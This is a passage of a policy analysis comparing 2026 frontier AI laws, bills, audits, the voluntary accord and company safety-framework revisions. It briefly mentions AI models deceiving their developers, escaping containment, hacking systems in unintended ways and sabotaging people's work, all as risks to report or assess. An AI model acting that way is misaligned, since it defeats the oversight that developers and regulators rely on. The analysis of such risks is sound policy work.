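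This audit may have been easier to accept because it avoided much of what companies had objected to in earlier bills. In 2024 Anthropic worried that auditors under SB 1047 would have to judge vague duties such as "reasonable care". The Illinois auditor has no such standard to apply. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 in 2025 feared that sensitive reports held by a state office would attract hackers. The May 19 redactions largely address that concern, although the amendments do not record who asked for them.

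### Why the audits may have survived

The extra year probably does not explain why Illinois kept mandatory audits. California's audits would not have started until 2030, two years later than those in Illinois, and its legislature still removed them.

A more likely explanation is that Illinois's bill added fewer new duties. In 2025, developers in California faced a new system of frameworks, incident reports and fines, and audits were one of many items to bargain over. By May 2026, they already had to prepare for most of those duties in two other states, so the audit was the main new requirement in Illinois. This is conjecture, and having one main new requirement could instead have helped opponents by letting them focus on it.

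Speed may also have helped. Only 16 days passed between the filing of the first AI text and the House vote, which left little time for organised opposition. California's cuts came in the second chamber, but the Illinois House changed nothing. Unlike Hochul in New York, Pritzker did not renegotiate the bill after it passed. At the signing he blamed congressional inaction on members "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. That suggests he was comfortable being seen to regulate the industry, but the remark was not specifically about audits.

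Illinois shows that a legislature can keep audit requirements in a frontier AI law and improve parts of them by amendment. SB 315 never contained a ban on releasing dangerous models, so it is not evidence that such a ban could survive the same process.

### Does the audit check safety or only consistency?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor mostly verifies whether a company followed a framework that the company itself wrote. If that framework lets senior managers approve a dangerous model after a review, as SB 53 also permits, an honest auditor would report substantial compliance once the managers had held the review and the company had published its summaries.

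The objection is largely right, and it is stronger because no version of SB 315 requires auditors to identify parts of a framework that are too unclear to judge. The audit that California dropped would have done this, and HB 4705 and an earlier Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had similar requirements. An auditor under SB 315 could still comment on vague wording when recommending improvements, but a developer with a vague framework has less to fear from this audit than from California's.

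Even so, the Illinois audit covers more than consistency, because Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its safeguards reliably block help with weapons, but its internal tests show that they often fail, an auditor who has seen the results should report the contradiction, even if the framework does not cover public announcements. The auditor can also compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a document and judge whether the company hid more than the law allows. Outsiders who see only the published version cannot make either check.

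The audit is yearly, so if a developer releases a model that its own framework forbids, the audit may not reveal the breach until months later. Before then, the state is most likely to learn of it from an employee. The act protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith, including those outside safety roles.

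## Bills in the US Congress in 2026, still without a final text

The US Congress had not enacted any frontier AI bill by early December 2026. The most developed text is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

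The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the bill gets a new number and must go through committee again. Any of the 2026 drafts could therefore become the starting text for a 2027 bill.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same six members released on June 4. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of it was unrelated to frontier safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists provisions on AI lessons in schools, layoff notices and liquid cooling for data centres. *Bipartisan AI oversight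 bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes FRONTIER as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long and deals only with the most capable models.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has basic duties | Developers of frontier models with over $50 million in revenue | All developers of frontier models | Stronger |
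| Who needs a safety framework | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Mixed |
| Licensed outside evaluators | Every six months, for all large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers only | Weaker for the middle tier |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None listed | Commerce Secretary | Stronger |
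| Catastrophic risk | Harm may build up over several incidents | Harm must come from a single incident | Weaker |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Stronger |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Weaker |
| Federal funding | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | No sum authorised | Weaker |
| Pre-emption | State laws on model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date | Narrower but permanent |

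The new coverage test counts spending, so it covers some of the well-funded start-ups that the RAISE Act's revenue threshold misses. A company that earned $60 million over three years while spending $1.5 billion on AI would probably have had no duties under the June draft, but under FRONTIER it would have to publish and follow a safety framework. A laboratory that sells nothing would still not have to do so, however much it spent.

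FRONTIER also lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill directs the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which tend to make dangerous models possible with less computing. If a developer learned to build such a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, Commerce could not lower the 10²⁶ threshold to cover it. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower its compute threshold.

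### Audits and licensed evaluators

The June draft would have required a large developer to hire a licensed evaluator, which both bills call an "independent verification organization", within a year of enactment and every six months after that. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with the state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the evaluator would have checked whether the developer complied with the act's transparency rules, including by following its own framework, and whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

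FRONTIER separates the jobs of auditor and licensed evaluator. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, on terms closely following those in Illinois's SB 315. The auditor would need no licence and would check only whether the company follows its own framework. The licensed evaluator, who judges whether the precautions are good enough, would now be compulsory only for very large developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

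A developer with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending would therefore have half as many outside checks as under the June draft. An unlicensed auditor would do them, and nobody would have to assess whether the developer's framework was adequate. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a fair argument about costs, but the company in this example has trained a model above the same compute threshold as its larger rivals, and the model could be just as dangerous.

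For the very largest developers, the new text is at least as strict. They would need both the yearly compliance audit and the licensed evaluator, whose work would cover models they use only internally. If the evaluator learned something that undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. But the duty to hire an evaluator would start only a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. If Commerce were slow, or no applicant qualified, very large developers would need only the audit.

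Licensing is the main difference between this system and the audits in Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supports the Illinois provisions but predicts that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. FRONTIER would push evaluators to be stricter. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification, praised the bill for letting evaluators compete on their methods while holding them all to one public standard.

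The FRONTIER bill would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless evaluator would therefore face almost no penalty other than losing its licence.

The public standard also allows more risk than its name suggests. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose users would gain $200 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, so an evaluator who compared only expected values could approve the model. The bill requires evaluators to consider probability and magnitude but does not specify how, so a cautious evaluator could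 give catastrophes more weight. The EU's draft Code of Practice dropped a similar cost-benefit route in 2024. Still, the evaluator would apply a standard that the developer did not write, which no auditor under the state laws can do.

It is less clear what happens when precautions fail the standard. Bullock pointed out that the June draft punished a developer for failing to hire an evaluator but perhaps not for ignoring one. FRONTIER adds a timetable that gives the developer 14 days to describe how it will carry out the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. But no clause expressly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations or to reach the acceptable level. A company could apparently submit an inadequate plan on time, pass the evaluator's critical opinion on to the Under Secretary and owe no fine. Commerce would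 at least know about the problem, and it could use its new emergency power in an extreme case.

### The power to suspend a model

The sponsors' summary of the June draft lists no power to stop a dangerous model. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

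- The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding.
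- The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This coverage would close the gap for distilled models that the RAISE Act's amendments opened.

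This is the largest addition of safety content in any of the federal texts, but unlike SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, it does not automatically ban the release of a dangerous model. A developer that has found its model dangerous can release it if its own framework allows, until the Secretary acts. An evaluator that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an order, but is not required to. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

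The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. On a literal reading, a model that carries a material risk today meets the definition even if no attack is near. A court might require something closer to an emergency, and the section's title would support that reading.

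The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12, as Bullock recounts, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. No law written for frontier models governed that decision, and the company had no due process. FRONTIER would replace such improvised measures with deadlines, written reasons and a hearing. But if the Commerce Secretary declined to act, no other agency could step in on the same grounds.

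### Catastrophic risk, incidents and whistleblowers

Both House texts set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. FRONTIER adds that the harm must arise from "a single incident". If a model helped 30 unconnected criminals poison two people each, the 60 victims could have been counted together under the June draft. Under FRONTIER, each case would be counted separately and none would be a catastrophe. The limit also excludes thousands of small frauds that add up to billions. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all have this limit, so on this point FRONTIER is weaker than the June draft but not weaker than state law.

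In another respect the definition is broader than SB 53's, because it covers help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" even when a person directs every step, as long as the help is not publicly available. A developer's framework would therefore have to address the risk of a criminal gang using a model to build software that shuts down hospitals.

The incident reporting rules became stronger. The June draft required developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, but it gave them 15 days and did not cover models that deceive their developers. FRONTIER shortens the deadline to 72 hours and adds serious cases of deception. Its rule on stolen weights is stricter than those in all three state laws, which generally require a report only after someone is injured.

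The July bill dropped the whistleblower section, which would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay. Bullock considered the section weak because state laws already protect such reports and it did not cover dangers that involve no violation of the law. Trahan's office had signalled that it might improve the section. Employees in California and Illinois can probably still use their states' protections, because FRONTIER's pre-emption clause does not mention whistleblowers.

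### How pre-emption weakens a rule without editing it

When Congress pre-empts a state law, the text of the statute can stay the same, but nobody can enforce the parts that conflict with the federal rule. Comparing the state's own drafts would not show this loss, so one has to compare what state law required of a developer with what federal law would require. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave a good test when he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

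Two earlier attempts to pre-empt state AI laws failed in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. In December, supporters of pre-emption gave up on adding it to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* observes that neither attempt included a meaningful federal standard.

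The June draft would have pre-empted more state law than its federal standard replaced. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. Trahan's office acknowledged, in a document quoted by Roll Call, that this would override California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of a law on watermarks. In return, the draft contained only a pilot programme for a documentation template. Bullock added that no existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how courts would read it. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the American Action Forum, another think tank, also questioned where development ends and deployment begins. For example, a state rule on chatbots for children might require a company to change how it trains the model.

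Bullock concluded that this clause made an otherwise good bill harmful on balance. He was willing to accept "one-to-one" pre-emption, in which federal law removes only the state duties it replaces. FRONTIER comes much closer to that. It pre-empts state duties on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting, and expressly spares child-protection laws and laws of general application. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it is not about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that FRONTIER's pre-emption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

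Even so, several state duties would disappear without an equivalent federal one.

- A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $700 million on AI over three years must have a safety framework under state law if it has trained a frontier model. It falls below FRONTIER's spending threshold, so it would no longer need one.
- SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. FRONTIER bans them only in the report that accompanies a new model, so a misleading speech or press release would fall outside it.
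- FRONTIER requires incident reports only for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but bars states from requiring them for any AI model. A state could not make a company report the theft of a smaller model designed for biology.
- Pre-emption would apparently begin on the day of enactment, because the bill sets no later date. Developers would have up to a year before the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor took effect.

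One sentence delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin would close the last gap. The first two gaps would matter most to a developer that finds its model dangerous, because they determine whether it must have a policy for that situation and whether it may still reassure the public.

FRONTIER's pre-emption is also permanent, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to revisit the subject or let the states return to it. Under FRONTIER, states could not strengthen their rules on these three subjects even if the federal ones proved too weak. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already said that the June draft turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

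FRONTIER's wording gives states two possible arguments for keeping or passing their own laws. First, the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new, though the sponsors clearly intend to cover existing laws. Second, a ban on releasing dangerous models is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so New York could perhaps re-enact the ban it removed from the RAISE Act.

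The sponsors argue for pre-emption partly on grounds of cost. Representative Erin Houchin warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). Her description fits a possible future better than the present, because the three states with frontier laws have copied most of each other's wording.

Bullock argues more convincingly that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to regulate this technology well. He cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in little detail. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the federal government or a participating state could ask a court to enforce the act's transparency rules. Federal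 capacity requires funding, but FRONTIER authorises neither the $300 million over three years nor the special pay for technical experts that the June draft authorised.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI also criticised the June draft as an inadequate response.

### The Senate negotiations

In September, Reuters reported on a separate Senate draft after interviewing two aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, so the details come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which summarizes the Reuters report.

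The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. In return, it would override state AI laws.

The Senate duty of care would be the first general conduct duty in any of these federal drafts. FRONTIER requires developers to follow their own frameworks and obey emergency orders, but does not require them to prevent catastrophes. The effect of the Senate duty would depend on its wording, which is not yet public. A duty to design with a "goal" in mind could be even weaker than SB 1047's "reasonable care" if a company could satisfy it by showing good intentions.

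The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised her own concerns. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected difficulties but still considered the Senate bill the most likely to lead to action that year.

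### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like FRONTIER, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and certify their own fitness. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft sets no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, and Commerce could never add any. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted the same race to the bottom as in Illinois. Under FRONTIER, an evaluator that took part in such a race would risk its licence.

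The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in FRONTIER, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft differs from FRONTIER mainly in who decides and when.

If an evaluator finds that a model already on the market gives effective help with a bioweapon, both texts require the evaluator to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could then suspend the model immediately and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case separately from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The model would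 stay available in the meantime unless the court granted temporary relief.

The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who previously worked on SB 1047, objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because a judge would reach this question only after Commerce had shown an imminent catastrophe, and would be unlikely to ignore that danger. It could matter more if the danger were uncertain and the harm to the company clear.

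One reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who can shut down a product without a judge's approval can use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. An improvised order had just cut off public access to one of Anthropic's models, and Hashim calls the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Anthropic's position is also consistent with its letters on SB 1047, in which it opposed court orders issued before harm occurs. But FRONTIER's expiry dates, written findings and hearings already address much of the danger of abuse, without leaving a dangerous model in use during a court case.

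The draft would pre-empt state law on the same three subjects as FRONTIER and leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Unlike FRONTIER, it would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would rule out the state ban on release that FRONTIER seems to allow. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, since state courts can currently hear such cases under general legal principles. The draft is meant to create a federal power to block models, but it could leave fewer ways to block one than exist now.

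Critics found some provisions better than FRONTIER's. Hashim praised the sections on developers' security protocols, containment failure, and the automation of AI research. Containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the environment meant to confine it. FRONTIER treats a loss of control as an incident to report and a risk to assess, but sets no specific rules for it. It does not mention the automation of AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. Adding the sections Hashim praised to FRONTIER would produce a stronger bill than either text.

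After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

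## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

Unlike legislatures, companies seldom publish their drafts, so outsiders rarely see what a company cut from a pledge or safety framework before announcing it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) contains little about how executives wrote the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, beyond Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the leaders had drafted the principles. Outsiders mostly have to judge voluntary commitments by comparing successive published versions, and by comparing what a company promised with what it later did.

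### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *Private sector helps lead the way*. Independent experts would do part of the testing, but O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The testing promise came under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but it did not make release depend on the results, so a developer could find a model dangerous and still release it without breaking the promise.

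Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. On paper, this promise went further than the final text of California's SB 1047 because it covered development as well as release. But each company chose its own thresholds and had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

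The 2026 accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has no such condition. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with Trump on September 29.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord with Trump, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven US companies | Sixteen companies from several regions, later twenty | Six US companies |
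| Condition for withholding a model | None | Yes, at thresholds each company sets | None |
| Outside check | Independent experts do part of the testing | Outside evaluations, as appropriate | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None | None announced |

All six signatories of the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the accord's four steps withdraws them. Each company has therefore still promised to hold back a model it finds too dangerous to make safe, although the more recent accord does not include that promise.

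Companies have kept these promises unevenly. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks among the twenty that had by then signed the Seoul commitments. Under the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models, but Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a model card. Google defended the delay by saying the release was experimental. The commitment set no deadline, so it is unclear whether Google broke it.

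Companies also sometimes hold models back when no outside body requires it. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026). That decision counts in favour of self-regulation. However, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. A hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face followed months later and prompted the latest push for safety rules.

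### What the 2026 accord added

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four layers. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

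This system of checks is more developed than the one in the 2023 commitments, which had no auditor of the controls and no role for the board. It also covers training. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, if a company designs a filter to block complete recipes for a toxin but not questions about individual steps, and the filter does that, the auditor can report that it works. A patient user could still get the whole recipe. Illinois's audits have a similar weakness, but the law sets rules on independence and requires a summary to be published. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board.

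The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies would still have auditors a year before Illinois's requirement begins.

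Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. As Duball points out, he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, although its power to act against companies that deceive consumers is probably the most direct federal route for punishing a broken public promise about safety. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees AI developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The December commitments nonetheless remain voluntary.

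Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that so much faith in self-policing was wise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories partly agreed with Pascal about regulation, stating in the accord that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

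### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable faster than it could apply the safeguards for their level. The policy allowed an exception because of competitors' actions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

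The October 2024 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept its main promise but widened the exception. If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own on the grounds that it would then add little to the overall risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the main promise, describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

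That general promise disappeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations alone. An appendix sets out when it would still delay a model. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, gives two such cases:

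- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

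Neither case covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a pause would be most damaging. The promise is also limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so neither case applies to a model that is dangerous only because it can help with biological weapons.

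Suppose Anthropic finds that its new model gives novices effective help with a known pathogen and that users can reliably get around its filters. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had promised not to deploy the model until its safeguards were adequate. Under version 3.4, it still commits to keeping protections for such models at least as robust as its current ones, but if those prove insufficient, it has no fixed duty to wait. It must assess the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the release. If the case for release depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve it.

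The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version has significant redactions. Another outside body checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. In April the trust gained the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself. Overall, the policy's disclosure duties and checks became stronger while its conduct duty became weaker, much as happened between SB 1047 and SB 53.

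In the same month, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This was already true, since no policy could have forced it to continue.

### Rules that changed close to the moment they would bind

In smaller edits to the same policy, Anthropic relaxed two requirements it had not met. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing. Tests in one area had also not been designed to show the safety margin that the old policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed at most minimal risk to safety.

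In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic said that someone seeking help with a weapon would be more likely to trick the public model than steal a copy, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because it was difficult to meet.

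The February 2026 rewrite came in similar circumstances. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, which concerned entry-level work, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". At the same time, it kept a related promise by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

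### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, graded risks from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version replaced those limits with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Models with high capability must have these safeguards before release, and those with critical capability must have them during development.

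The same version added an exception that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

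Google DeepMind's most important change was to weaken a commitment in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the May 2024 version, if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would" put development or deployment on hold, or take extra steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may involve" a hold, and its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The September 2025 version strengthened another part of the framework by extending safety reviews before release to some large-scale internal uses.

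OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore all qualified their promises on this point, and Anthropic later replaced its promise.

### Can one company promise to stop?

Anthropic defends the rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

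The argument has some force, because one company's restraint may protect very few people if five others are about to release models that help with weapons. But its force varies by case. A company might pause for only three weeks while engineers repair a filter, and its model might be the only one with a particular dangerous skill. The old promise would have covered such a case even if other developers were close behind.

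Much of the criticism was about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and held the company responsible for that. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that employees had created the impression directly by saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

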